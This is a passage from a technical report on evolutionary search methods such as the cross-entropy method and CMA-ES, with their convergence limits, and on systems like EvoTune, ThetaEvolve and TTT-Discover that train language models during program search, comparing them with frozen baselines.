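where $x_{(i),j}$ is bit $j$ of the $i$-th best candidate. As Doerr and Zheng (2019) note in *Sharp Bounds for Genetic Drift in EDAs*, the basic cross-entropy method for bits is this same rule, except that $\alpha$ may change over time. With $\alpha = 1$ the rule becomes the univariate marginal distribution algorithm, which forgets the old probabilities completely. The compact genetic algorithm draws only two candidates per round, and wherever they differ it shifts the bit's probability by a fixed amount towards the better one. All three treat the bits as independent. More elaborate versions also model the dependencies between them.

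### Stalling on an endless slope

Suppose the score is $x$, with no upper limit, and the generator starts as a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each round keeps the top 10% of candidates and refits the mean and standard deviation to them, with $\alpha = 1$. The batches are large enough that sampling error doesn't matter.

The top 10% of a standard normal distribution lies above $z = 1.282$. Its mean is $\phi(z)/0.1 = 1.755$, where $\phi$ is the normal density, and its variance is

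$$1 + 1.282 \times 1.755 - 1.755^2 = 0.169,$$

so its standard deviation is 0.411. Each round therefore moves the mean by 1.755 of the current standard deviations and then multiplies the standard deviation by 0.411. The moves form a geometric series:

$$1.755\,(1 + 0.411 + 0.411^2 + \dots) = \frac{1.755}{1-0.411} \approx 2.98.$$

The mean never exceeds 2.98, although better points always exist. After ten rounds the standard deviation is about 0.00014, so a score of 3.1 is more than 800 standard deviations above the mean.

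A frozen generator would find better candidates than the refitted loop. With 1,000 candidates a round, the expected best score in the first round is 3.24. In the second round of the refitted loop it falls to 3.09, because the narrower spread lowers the best score by more than the higher mean raises it. Ten rounds of 1,000 draws from the frozen distribution have an expected best of 3.85. A frozen generator that adds standard normal noise to the best stored candidate gains about 3.24 every round and reaches 32 after ten. The refitted loop raises the average proposal from 0 to almost 3 but lowers the expected best of many proposals, as in some of the pass@k experiments.

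The mean still stalls if the elite fraction changes. It stops at 2.01 when each round keeps the top half of the samples, and at 3.87 when each round keeps the top 1%. Smoothing only delays the stall. If the mean and the standard deviation each go only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to their refitted values, every round moves the mean by $1.755\alpha$ standard deviations and multiplies the standard deviation by $1 - 0.589\alpha$. The $\alpha$ cancels when the moves are summed over all rounds, so the mean still stops at 2.98.

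The narrowing is useful if the optimum lies within the range of the first batch, because the generator then closes in on it. Hansen (2016) says in *The CMA Evolution Strategy* that the flaw can become marginal with large batches and a wide initial distribution. It is most dangerous with small batches, which may not surround the optimum at any point in the search.

### How CMA-ES keeps moving

Hansen traces the shrinkage to the point from which the refit measures the spread. The cross-entropy method measures the elites' distance from their own mean, while the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES, measures it from the *old* mean and so estimates the size of the steps that led to success. In the example, the average squared step of an elite, measured from the old mean, is $0.169 + 1.755^2 = 3.25$. The new standard deviation is the square root of that, so the spread grows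 by a factor of 1.80 every round.

| After round | Mean, refit around new mean | Spread | Mean, refit around old mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 0.411 | 1.75 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 2.48 | 0.169 | 4.92 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 2.77 | 0.070 | 10.6 | 5.86 |
| 5 | 2.95 | 0.012 | 39.4 | 19.0 |
| 10 | 2.98 | 0.00014 | 790 | 362 |

Both versions use the same scores and selection rule. Hansen shows that, on a slope, measuring from the old mean makes the spread grow whenever the elites are less than half of the batch.

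The full CMA-ES searches in many dimensions and changes more cautiously. Its generator is a normal distribution with mean $m$, overall step size $\sigma$ and covariance matrix $C$, which sets the shape and direction of the cloud of candidates. In slightly simplified form, the updates are

$$
\begin{aligned}
m_{t+1} &= \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, x_{(i)}\\
C_{t+1} &= (1-c_1-c_2)\,C_t + c_1\, p\,p^\top + c_2 \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, y_{(i)}\, y_{(i)}^\top, \qquad y_{(i)} = \frac{x_{(i)}-m_t}{\sigma_t}\\
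\sigma_{t+1} &= \sigma_t \exp\!\left[\frac{c_\sigma}{d_\sigma}\left(\frac{\lVert p_\sigma\rVert}{\mathbb{E}\lVert\mathcal N(0,I)\rVert}-1\right)\right].
\end{aligned}
$$

The weights $w_i$ favour the best candidates. The learning rates are $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_\sigma$, and $d_\sigma$ damps changes in step size. The vectors $p$ and $p_\sigma$ are *evolution paths*, running sums of the mean's recent moves. If successive moves point the same way, the path is longer than random moves would make it, and the step size grows. If the moves cancel out, the step size shrinks.

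Chotard, Auger and Hansen (2012), in *Cumulative Step-size Adaptation on Linear Functions*, proved that this rule makes steps grow geometrically on a slope. They studied a simpler strategy that keeps only the best of $\lambda$ candidates and leaves the covariance matrix fixed. Let $e_1$ be the expected value of the best of $\lambda$ standard normal draws and $e_2$ the expected value of its square. In $D$ dimensions, the logarithm of the step size grows per round by

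$$\frac{1}{2 d_\sigma D}\Big[\,2(1-c)\,e_1^2 + c\,(e_2-1)\Big],$$

where $1/c$ is roughly the number of rounds the path remembers. With ten candidates, ten dimensions, $d_\sigma = 1$ and $c = 1/\sqrt{10}$, the step size grows by about 21% a round and doubles in just under four. With no memory of earlier moves ($c = 1$), it grows by about 9%. With only two candidates and no memory, it wanders at random.

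*Natural evolution strategies* reach similar updates by asking which small change to the generator would raise the expected score fastest:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\, F^{-1}\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi_{\theta_t}(x_i).$$

Here $\eta$ is a learning rate and $u_i$ is larger for better candidates. The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how much a change in the parameters changes the distribution, so the update doesn't depend on how the distribution is parameterized. Without $F^{-1}$, the update is the basic gradient of reinforcement learning. CMA-ES without its paths and separate step-size rule is a special case of the full update. For a normal distribution, the formula also measures spread from the old mean, so these strategies can also widen the distribution on a slope.

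### Where the gains compound, and why they stop

On the endless slope, the gains compound in the full sense. Every update widens the spread, which makes the next move longer. The frozen generator with a store gains 3.24 every round, while the gains of the loop in the right-hand columns grow by a factor of 1.80 each round. The batch size stays the same, so this is also acceleration. But difficulty never rises in this example, since a point at 790 is as easy to improve on as a point at 0.

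Real slopes end, and steps have to shrink near an optimum, but the error, or distance to the optimum, still falls geometrically. Gissler (2026) proves this in *Linear convergence of evolution strategies to local minima* for an evolution strategy that adapts its mean and step size but not its covariance matrix. The function must be smooth and bowl-shaped near the optimum, the search must start close to it with a small step, and the strategy's settings must meet certain conditions, including that steps grow on a slope. The error then falls geometrically at the same rate as on an exact quadratic bowl, with a probability that can be as close to one as desired. The probability can't be exactly one, because a sample from a normal distribution can always land outside the region near the optimum. Earlier work had proved geometric convergence for CMA-ES itself, but only on functions with ellipsoidal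 contours.

Near an optimum, a loop that updates its generator improves much faster than one with a frozen generator. Suppose the frozen generator adds noise of fixed size to the best stored candidate, and the remaining distance $r$ to the optimum is much smaller than the noise. In $D$ dimensions, the chance that a proposal lands closer than $r$ is proportional to $r^D$. In ten dimensions, every tenfold reduction in error therefore makes the next improvement ten billion times less likely. The updated loop needs the same number of evaluations for each tenfold reduction. According to Hansen, an evolution strategy that performs optimally on a round bowl shrinks its steps by a factor of about 1.28 every $D$ evaluations. At that rate, a tenfold reduction takes about $9.2D$ evaluations, or 92 in ten dimensions.

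Whether this counts as acceleration depends on the scale used to measure progress. Progress per evaluation is constant when measured in correct digits, but each round improves the score itself by less than the one before, because less remains to gain.

Even when progress is measured in correct digits, CMA-ES can accelerate for a while as it learns the covariance matrix $C$. In a long, narrow valley, a round distribution wastes most of its candidates on the steep sides. As $C$ adapts to the valley's shape, more candidates fall along it, which can cut the number of evaluations by orders of magnitude on badly scaled problems. Once $C$ fits the valley, the problem is equivalent to searching a round bowl. The distribution's parameters can't express anything more about the local shape, so the search then gains correct digits at a fixed rate. The steps must keep shrinking to maintain that rate,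 but shrinking them doesn't increase it.

The search may also settle at a local optimum rather than the global one. Hansen says step-size control keeps the distribution from collapsing too early but doesn't prevent this. Gissler demonstrates the problem on a standard ten-dimensional test function with many local minima. When the strategy starts near one that isn't the global minimum, it converges there geometrically, just as it does near the global minimum.

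### A limit for any search that only compares scores

CMA-ES uses the order of the scores and ignores their size. A better update rule can't escape geometric convergence if comparisons are all it has to work with. Teytaud and Gelly (2006), in *General lower bounds for evolutionary algorithms*, prove this by counting. A comparison between two candidates has two possible outcomes, so $n$ comparisons can steer the search in at most $2^n$ different ways. To find an optimum that could be anywhere in a $D$-dimensional cube to within $\varepsilon$, the search needs on the order of $(1/\varepsilon)^D$ different possible answers. If it must succeed with probability at least $1-\delta$, and $N(\varepsilon)$ is the number of points that fit in the cube at a distance of at least $2\varepsilon$ from one another, then

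$$n \ge \log_2 N(\varepsilon) + \log_2(1-\delta), \qquad\text{so the error is at best of order } 2^{-n/D}.$$

Locating the optimum in ten dimensions to one part in a thousand along each axis requires picking one of $10^{30}$ cells, which takes about 100 comparisons. Each further tenfold increase in precision along every axis takes at least another 33. The 92 evaluations on a round bowl are within a factor of three of that minimum of 33, so even a perfect comparison-based update rule would gain little there.

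The proof doesn't limit memory, computing power or how sophisticated the update rule is, so it would also hold for a loop that redesigned its own update rule. It assumes that the optimum could be anywhere, that the guarantee covers every problem in the class, and that the evaluator has only finitely many possible outcomes, so it doesn't cover methods that use exact scores or gradients. A language model trained on existing GPU code starts with information about where good kernels lie, and a test program that returns a runtime supplies more than one bit, so the constants in the bound don't apply to such systems.

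Per evaluation rather than per comparison, the result depends on how finely the algorithm ranks candidates. A rule that only divides a batch of $N$ candidates into winners and losers has at most $2^N$ outcomes, or one bit per evaluation, so its convergence is also geometric at best. But an algorithm that ranks each new candidate against all earlier ones could learn more from each successive evaluation, because the hundredth candidate can take any of 100 ranks and the thousandth any of 1,000. Teytaud and Gelly constructed a problem on which this beats geometric convergence, though they concede that the problem is very artificial, since the ranking itself encodes where the optimum is.

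*Lower bounds for evolution strategies using VC-dimension* (Teytaud and Fournier, 2008) closes this gap for problems where the sets of all points scoring better than some threshold have a finite *VC dimension* $V$. $V$ is the size of the largest group of points from which these sets can pick out every possible subgroup, and it equals $D+1$ for round bowls. On such problems, $n$ candidates can have at most $2^{4Vn}$ different rankings, so each evaluation supplies at most $4V$ bits, and convergence is geometric at best even with a complete archive.

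Their results also show that when a rule only selects winners from the newest batch, the information per round is at most $V\log_2 N$ bits. Going from a thousand candidates a round to a million only doubles that limit, but requires a thousand times as many evaluations.

Noise in the scores can remove the geometric convergence. *Evolution Strategies with Additive Noise* proves that for a wide family of strategies without large mutations, the shortfall from the best score falls no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ evaluations, up to logarithmic factors, so ten times the accuracy takes about a hundred times as many evaluations. *Noisy Optimization* (2016) shows that on noisy quadratic functions, a comparison-based method can reach $1/n$, which is much faster but still not geometric, by testing candidates far from the current best guess while moving the guess only slightly.

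### Random drift

The generator also changes for reasons unrelated to the score. Suppose a bit has no effect on the score. Its probability of being one starts at one half, but the $k$ elites in a round rarely contain exactly as many ones as zeros. The update carries this chance imbalance into the generator, which then samples the next batch. The probability is as likely to rise as to fall, but it eventually ends up at or near zero or one, and the search then almost never proposes the other value.

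The update leaves the expected value of $p$ unchanged but gives it a variance of $\alpha^2 p(1-p)/k$. The expected value of the remaining variation, $p(1-p)$, falls by that amount, so each round multiplies it by $1-\alpha^2/k$. With 50 elites, the expected variation halves in about 34 rounds without smoothing and in about 3,500 rounds with $\alpha = 0.1$. Doerr and Zheng prove that the expected time until $p$ leaves the range from one quarter to three quarters is of order $k/\alpha^2$. They also cite a proof that the cross-entropy method with constant smoothing ends up proposing a single candidate, and that chance partly determines which one.

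Drift does harm because a bit that has no effect on the score now can affect it later. In some benchmarks the score depends on one block of bits until that block is right, then on the next block, and so on. By the time a late block matters, drift may have fixed some of its bits at the wrong value. With too few elites, the univariate algorithm's runtime on one such benchmark grows exponentially with the number of elites. Doerr and Zheng suspect that drift is the cause. A common safeguard is to keep every probability between $1/D$ and $1-1/D$ for strings of $D$ bits, but a probability that reaches one of those limits recovers slowly.

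The other remedy is to learn more slowly. Doerr and Zheng show that if the compact genetic algorithm runs on $D$ bits for $F$ evaluations and shifts each probability by at most $1/(4\sqrt{F\ln(20D)})$ per comparison, then with probability at least 90% no neutral bit's probability leaves the middle range. For 100 bits and 10,000 evaluations, the largest shift this allows is about 1/1,100. A bit's probability then needs about 550 rounds to go from one half to one, even if the better value wins every time.

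CMA-ES has a different protection. If selection is random, the expected values of its mean, covariance matrix and log step size don't change, so noise alone doesn't systematically narrow the search. Noise does narrow the search in the cross-entropy refit, because the variance of $k$ randomly chosen candidates around their own mean is on average $(k-1)/k$ of the original. A neutral bit loses the same fraction, $1/k$, per round. Diversity collapse in neural generators is a related problem on a much larger scale.

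### The breeder's equation

Plant and animal breeders run a similar loop and have a formula for its gains. The breeder's equation is

$$\text{response} = h^2 S.$$

The *selection differential* $S$ is how far the selected parents' average exceeds the population average, and the heritability $h^2$ is the share of the visible variation that parents reliably pass on. With a heritability of 0.3, if maize plants yield 100 grams of grain on average and the selected parents yield 120 grams, the next generation should average 106 grams. The other 14 grams of the parents' lead came from good soil, luck and gene combinations that don't survive reproduction.

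Breeders also write $S$ as $i\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the trait's standard deviation and $i$ is the *selection intensity*. Keeping the top 10% of a normally distributed trait gives an $i$ of 1.755, as in the stalling example, which is the breeder's equation with a heritability of one. The example stalls because selection removes 83% of the variance every round and nothing replaces it. In a real population, shuffling the parents' genes restores part of the lost variation and mutation adds more. Heinz Mühlenbein, who introduced the univariate algorithm with Gerhard Paass in 1996, published a paper on the equation for response to selection the following year.

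The algorithm's drift also has an exact counterpart in population genetics. A population with $k$ equally successful parents loses a fraction $1/(2k)$ of its genetic variation per generation by chance. The factor of 2 arises because plants and animals usually carry two copies of each gene. The algorithm's strings carry one, so the corresponding loss is $1/k$.

This creates a conflict between early gains and total gains. Suppose that many genes have small effects, heritability is low, no mutations occur and genetic variance is lost only through drift. The response in each generation is then proportional to $i$ times the remaining variance. Since that variance lasts for a number of generations proportional to $k$, the total response is proportional to $i \times k$. Out of 1,000 plants, keeping the best 100 gives $1.755 \times 100 \approx 176$, and keeping the best 500 gives $0.798 \times 500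 = 399$. Keeping 500 produces less than half the gain in the first generation but 2.3 times the total gain, so a trial that lasted only a few generations would favour keeping 100.

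## Training a language model inside an evolutionary search

A language model, with its billions of parameters, is a much less predictable generator than a bell curve, and there is no theorem for how updating it on a few thousand scored programs will change its next proposals. Search loops built around language models also keep an archive, so one round can help the next through both the weights and the stored programs. Three systems, EvoTune, ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover, retrain the model during the search, and their papers also compare it with a frozen model.

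### EvoTune: new data, old weights

EvoTune, built by Surina and colleagues, adds training to a search modelled on FunSearch. The language model writes short Python functions, each of which makes one kind of decision inside a larger algorithm. There are three tasks. In bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and the function ranks the bins that could take each item. In the travelling salesman problem, it selects connections for a route-improving algorithm to avoid. In flatpack, it decides where to place small blocks to cover as much of a grid as possible. The evaluator runs every function on a fixed validation set of problems and measures the *optimality gap*, which is how far the results fall short of the optimum or of a bound on it.

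A round goes as follows:

1. The system picks one of six islands at random and draws two programs with different scores from it, favouring high scores.
2. It puts both programs and their scores in a prompt that asks for a better one.
3. The model writes eight answers. The evaluator runs them, and the valid programs go back into the same island.
4. After every 400 rounds, or 3,200 answers, the system retrains the model.

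EvoTune retrains its model with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. It splits the valid programs for each prompt into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half and pairs them at random across the halves. It also pairs programs that failed with programs that ran. Then it drops every pair whose better program scores below the 30th percentile of recent programs, so the cutoff rises as the search improves.

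For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, let $u = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)$ be its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the original model. Write $u_+$ for the better answer of a pair and $u_-$ for the worse one. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(u_+) - h(u_-)\,]\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

with $\beta = 0.4$. The usual choice is $h(u) = \log u$, which corresponds to a penalty called reverse KL. EvoTune uses $h(u) = -1/u$, which corresponds to forward KL. Forward KL penalises the trained model for giving little probability to answers the original model would often write, so it protects variety.

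The second choice can require a much smaller change to the model's probabilities. The loss on one pair falls to 0.13 when the bracket reaches 5. With the logarithm, $u_+$ must be $e^5$, or about 148, times $u_-$ to get there. With $-1/u$, cutting the worse answer's probability to a sixth is enough, even if the better one's stays the same. In a test on bin packing, both versions beat the frozen loop, and the forward version found the better programs.

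Surina and colleagues also tried a training method much closer to cross-entropy refitting, in which the model learns to imitate programs that score above a rising threshold. This method did worse than training on pairs and was more sensitive to its settings.

Every update restarts from the original weights, so a bad update can't do lasting damage to them. Gains can compound only through the data, if a retrained model writes better programs and these make better training pairs for the next update. A full run of 22,400 programs includes seven updates, but the last comes too late to affect the run. Two updates have had a chance to help by 9,600 programs, four by 16,000 and six by 22,400.

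### Does EvoTune's lead grow?

Surina and colleagues compared the search with a frozen version, which is the same search without training. They ran both versions with ten seeds on each of three small models: Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), Granite 3.1 (2 billion) and Phi 3.5 Mini (3.8 billion). Their main measure is the average gap of the 50 best programs found so far, which depends less on a single lucky find than the best score does.

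In the table below, the lead is the frozen loop's average gap on the validation set minus EvoTune's. Gaps are percentages for bin packing and the travelling salesman problem, and fractions for flatpack. The last two columns show the ratio of EvoTune's improvement to the frozen loop's over a stretch of 6,400 programs.

| Task and model | Lead at 9,600 | Lead at 16,000 | Lead at 22,400 | Ratio of gains, 9,600 to 16,000 | Ratio of gains, 16,000 to 22,400 |
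|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing, Llama | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Bin packing, Granite | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Bin packing, Phi | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Salesman, Llama | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Salesman, Granite | 0.019 | 0.024 | 0.030 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Salesman, Phi | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.032 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Flatpack, Llama | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
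| Flatpack, Granite | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Flatpack, Phi | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

EvoTune is ahead in all 27 comparisons, which is strong evidence of an advantage at equal sample counts. It also leads in all nine cases at the full budget when the programs are tested on new problems of the same kind.

The evidence that the lead grows is weaker. Surina and colleagues say that it grows in most cases, and between the first and last budgets it does so in seven of the nine. But one of the seven is Granite on bin packing, where the lead goes from 0.14 to 0.15, and with Phi on bin packing it shrinks from 0.66 to 0.48. If the errors at the two budgets are independent, the increase for Llama on bin packing is about two standard errors, and every other increase is less than one and a half. Assuming independence probably overstates the uncertainty, since the same runs supply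 both figures. Seven increases against one decrease is also a lopsided count for pure noise, but the results are still thin support for a general claim that the lead grows.

The pattern mostly disappears for the single best program, which is the one someone running the search would use. For that program, the lead grows in five cases and shrinks in four. For Llama on bin packing, it rises from 0.26 to 0.63, then falls to 0.38.

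The ratio of gains is the better test of compounding, and it can move in the opposite direction to the lead. With Llama on bin packing, where the lead grew most, EvoTune gained twice as much as the frozen loop in the first stretch but only a fifth more in the second. With Phi, where the lead shrank, the ratio rose from 0.7 to 1.1. Overall, the ratio rises in six cases, falls in two and stays level in one. That leans towards compounding, particularly because EvoTune starts each stretch with better programs, which should be harder to improve. But two stretches are too few to establish a trend, and the flatpack ratios rest on gains of a few thousandths, so rounding alone could change them a lot.

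The table's source figures show more clearly that EvoTune's own gains did not accelerate. They were smaller in the second stretch than in the first in eight of the nine cases, and equal in the ninth.

Tuning the learning rate may also have helped EvoTune on bin packing. Surina and colleagues chose each model's learning rate by its results on the bin-packing validation set and kept those settings for the other two tasks, so EvoTune's leads on the travelling salesman and flatpack tasks are the fairer test. They also report that nearly every training run raised the average score, but raising the scores of the top programs took more careful tuning. The refitted bell curve had the same weakness, since its average score improved but its best score did not.

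### ThetaEvolve: learning from a changing archive

ThetaEvolve, the system of Wang and colleagues, carries the model's weights over from one round to the next. Each round draws 32 parent programs from the archive, and the model writes 16 edits of each. The evaluator scores the 512 new programs, which then go into the archive, and the model takes a reinforcement-learning step from its current weights.

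The learning algorithm, GRPO, compares each program with the others that came from the same prompt. If $r_1,\dots,r_{16}$ are their rewards, the update pushes the probability of program $i$ up or down in proportion to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

An edit therefore gets credit only for getting a higher reward than the other edits of the same parent, not for starting from a strong parent. If all 16 edits get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

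The archive holds up to 10,000 programs on ten islands. Each island sorts its programs into a grid of cells by features such as complexity, and a new program replaces the occupant of its cell only if it scores higher. This keeps unusual programs available even if their scores are mediocre. As the archive improves, the training task shifts from repairing poor programs to improving good ones. *PACEvolve++* (2026), a paper on a later system of this kind, says that ThetaEvolve highlights the importance of learning as the search changes, rather than relying only on fixed prompts.

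A strong parent creates a perverse incentive. Most edits make it worse, so a model can collect a high reward by handing it back unchanged. ThetaEvolve removes the incentive with a scale of penalties:

| Result of the edit | Reward |
|---|---|
| The answer contains no edit | −0.4 |
| The program is equivalent to one already in the archive | −0.3 |
| The program crashes, runs out of time or returns nothing | −0.2 |
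| The solution breaks the rules, for example with overlapping circles | −0.1 |
| Anything else | The evaluator's score, rescaled on some tasks |

The check for repeats covers the whole archive, not just the parent, because a model in training might memorise old successes and reproduce them.

Wang and colleagues tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The circle-packing task is to fit 26 circles into a unit square and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. Two other tasks ask for a function that tightens a bound in mathematical analysis, called an autocorrelation inequality, and the fourth asks for a 29-by-29 matrix of ones and minus ones with a large determinant. These are the means over three seeds, with the number of rounds in brackets:

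| Task and model | Trained | Frozen, same rounds | Frozen, more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing, 1.5B (higher is better) | 2.350 (200) | 2.027 (200) | 2.099 (600) |
| Circle packing, 8B | 2.63598 (65) | 2.63542 (65) | 2.63595 (100) |
| Third inequality, 1.5B (lower is better) | 1.641 (200) | 1.683 (200) | 1.677 (600) |
| Third inequality, 8B | 1.521 (65) | 1.550 (65) | 1.549 (100) |
| Matrix, 1.5B (higher is better) | 0.481 (100) | 0.326 (100) | 0.492 (300) |
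| Matrix, 8B | 0.570 (65) | 0.550 (65) | 0.552 (100) |
| Second inequality, 8B (higher is better) | 0.944 (65) | 0.941 (65) | 0.942 (100) |

With the small model on circle packing, the trained runs averaged 2.35 after 200 rounds, while the frozen runs averaged 2.10 after 600. The trained runs ended at 2.52, 2.29 and 2.24, and the frozen runs at 2.25, 2.19 and 1.86, so the best frozen run slightly beat the worst trained one. Elsewhere, the paper gives a count of 307,200 programs for the same trained result, which is equivalent to 600 rounds. The trained runs may therefore have used as many programs as the frozen runs rather than a third as many, though their average is higher in either case.

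With the 8B model, the difference on circle packing shrinks to 0.00003 against the longer frozen runs. Two of the three frozen runs had already reached 2.63598, about the best packing known, so training had almost no room to help. Training still helped the 8B model on the third inequality, where both loops still had room to improve. The lead over the longer frozen runs there was 0.028 with the 8B model and 0.035 with the small one.

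Wang and colleagues say that training consistently beats the frozen loop, even with fewer rounds. The means support this in six of the seven rows. On the matrix task with the small model, 300 frozen rounds had a better mean than 100 trained ones, though the best single run used training.

Beating AlphaEvolve's circle packing, one of the paper's two headline records, did not require training, since the frozen 8B runs did it too. The other record, on the first autocorrelation inequality (not in the table), came from a search with no training that started from AlphaEvolve's own solution.

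A control run rules out the possibility that the gains came only from the small model learning to write edits in the right format. In that run, Wang and colleagues gave the same reward to every properly formatted edit that changed the program, regardless of its score. On the third inequality, this training reached a mean of 1.678, no better than the frozen loop's 1.677, while training on real scores reached 1.641.

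That last figure depended on how they rescaled the scores. With a more aggressive rescaling, the trained mean was 1.654, still better than the frozen mean, but the best trained run was worse than the best frozen run. For a new problem, they advise running the frozen loop first and setting the scale from its scores, which adds the compute of a frozen search to that of the trained one.

### Why training needs the archive

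Wang and colleagues also trained the model with every attempt starting from the initial program. This did much worse than ThetaEvolve, and worse than even the frozen loop with its archive.

They explain the failure with a simple probability argument. Suppose an excellent program lies $N$ edits away from the initial one, and the model makes the $i$-th edit correctly with probability $\epsilon_i$. The probability $\epsilon$ of writing the excellent program in one go satisfies, roughly,

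$$\epsilon \;\ge\; \prod_{i=1}^{N} \epsilon_i.$$

If the product of the $N$ step probabilities is most of $\epsilon$, a typical step has a probability of about $\epsilon^{1/N}$, which is far larger than $\epsilon$. For example, let $\epsilon$ be one in ten billion and $N$ be ten. A search that always starts from the initial program has about one chance in 100,000 of finding the excellent program in 100,000 attempts. But each step succeeds one time in ten, so a search that stores every success needs about a hundred attempts.

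The same numbers apply to reinforcement learning, which can only reinforce what the model has already produced. If no attempt gets near an excellent program, there is nothing to reinforce. The archive supplies successes within reach, and training on them makes the next ones more likely. This assumes that every intermediate program scores well enough for the archive to keep it. Stepwise search loses much of this benefit when reaching a better design requires going through worse ones.

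A poor archive can also cancel the benefit of training. When Wang and colleagues replaced the islands and the grid with a plain queue ordered by score, the trained small model averaged 2.05 on circle packing, below the 2.10 averaged by the frozen loop with the full archive.

### TTT-Discover: one great solution instead of a good average

The kernel run described at the start of this report used TTT-Discover, from Yuksekgonul and colleagues. Like ThetaEvolve, TTT-Discover keeps its trained weights from round to round. The two differ mainly in what they train the model to maximise and in how they choose which programs to extend.

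Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward. In a search, the average hardly matters. A model that writes 500 broken kernels and one record-breaking one has done its job, while a model that reliably writes decent kernels has not. Training on the average may even favour safe proposals over risky ones that could set a record. TTT-Discover maximises a different quantity for each starting program $s$:

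$$J_\beta(\theta) = \log\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid d,s)}\big[e^{\beta R(x)}\big].$$

The gradient of $J_\beta$ weights each candidate in proportion to $e^{\beta R(x)}$. When $\beta$ is close to zero, maximising $J_\beta$ is nearly the same as maximising the average reward. As $\beta$ grows, the objective depends increasingly on the best outcomes.

No fixed $\beta$ worked well everywhere. A large $\beta$ made training unstable early on, and a small one gave almost no signal later, when the remaining improvements were tiny. The system therefore chooses a new $\beta$ for each group of 64 candidates. It raises $\beta$ until the weights have a KL divergence of $\ln 2$ from equal weights, which is as concentrated as splitting all the weight evenly among half of the group.

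Suppose one kernel is faster than the other 63, which tie. It gets 31% of the total weight, about 20 times an equal share. Its share is the same whether it is 1% or 50% faster, because $\beta$ adjusts to the scale of the rewards. This matters late in a search, when a 1% improvement may be a record. CMA-ES handles shrinking improvements more crudely, by using only the ranking of the scores.

To choose starting points, TTT-Discover adapts a rule from the game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero. It gives every stored program $s$ the value

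$$Q(s) + c\,\Delta\, P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}$$

and extends the programs with the highest values. $Q(s)$ is the best score among the programs that came directly from $s$, or the score of $s$ itself if the search hasn't extended it yet. $P(s)$ is larger for programs that rank higher in the archive, $\Delta$ is the range of scores in the archive, and $c$ is a constant, set to 1. $T$ counts all extensions so far, and $n(s)$ counts those of $s$ and its descendants. A program that the search has extended many times loses most of its second term, so others get a turn.

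TTT-Discover's search uses the best result of a move, where AlphaZero uses the average, for the same reason that TTT-Discover's training objective favors the best result. The search never extends a program and one of its ancestors in the same round. It keeps only the two best offspring of each parent and the 1,000 best programs overall, not counting the initial programs, which it always keeps.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared the result with plain sampling and with OpenEvolve, an imitation of AlphaEvolve. Both used the same model, kept frozen, and the same number of samples, 25,600. Erdős's minimum overlap problem is to split a run of whole numbers into two sets of equal size so that no difference between their members occurs too often. The denoising task is to clean up measurements of gene activity in single cells, and the fishing-net task comes from a programming contest.

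| Problem | Plain sampling | OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 | 0.380924 |
| First inequality (lower is better) | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 | 1.50314 |
| Second inequality (higher is better) | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 | 0.9610 |
| Denoising, blood cells (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
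| Fishing net (higher is better) | 554,171 | not run | 567,062 | 566,997 |

TTT-Discover beat both plain sampling and OpenEvolve on every problem, though not always by much. On the minimum overlap problem, plain sampling also beat the earlier record and achieved about two fifths of TTT-Discover's improvement over the best human result. On denoising, OpenEvolve came within 0.01 of TTT-Discover. Neither comparison isolates the effect of training, because plain sampling has no archive and the length limit cut off many of OpenEvolve's answers.

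With an 8B model and fewer samples, TTT-Discover reached 1.50525 on the first inequality, against 1.50681 for ThetaEvolve. Yuksekgonul and colleagues credit their objective and selection rule. But TTT-Discover trained its model and ThetaEvolve's figure came from a run without training, so the comparison can't rank the two training methods. On the second inequality, where ThetaEvolve did train, the scores were close, at 0.9472 for TTT-Discover and 0.9468 for ThetaEvolve. *HarnessTTT* (October 2026) still lists both systems among those with strong records for models of up to 10 billion parameters.

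### Separating the archive from the weights

The opening example compared a loop that had both an archive and training with plain sampling that had neither. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also ran the two missing combinations on the TriMul kernel, again with 25,600 samples each. These are the best runtimes in microseconds, timed on their own test system:

| | No archive | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 5,352 | 2,061 |
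| Training | 5,274 | 1,203 |

The archive accounted for most of the reduction in the best runtime, cutting it by 61% on its own. Training alone cut it by 1.5%, which could easily be luck. Adding training to the archive cut it by a further 42%, enough to beat the best human kernel (1,371 microseconds), which the loop with a frozen model had not done.

The effects of training and the archive therefore don't simply add up. If training had reduced the runtime by the same proportion with or without the archive, the full system would have reached about 2,030 microseconds, but it reached 1,203. How much training contributes depends on what it is added to. It reduces the runtime by 1.5% when added to plain sampling and by 42% when added to the frozen loop, which already has an archive.

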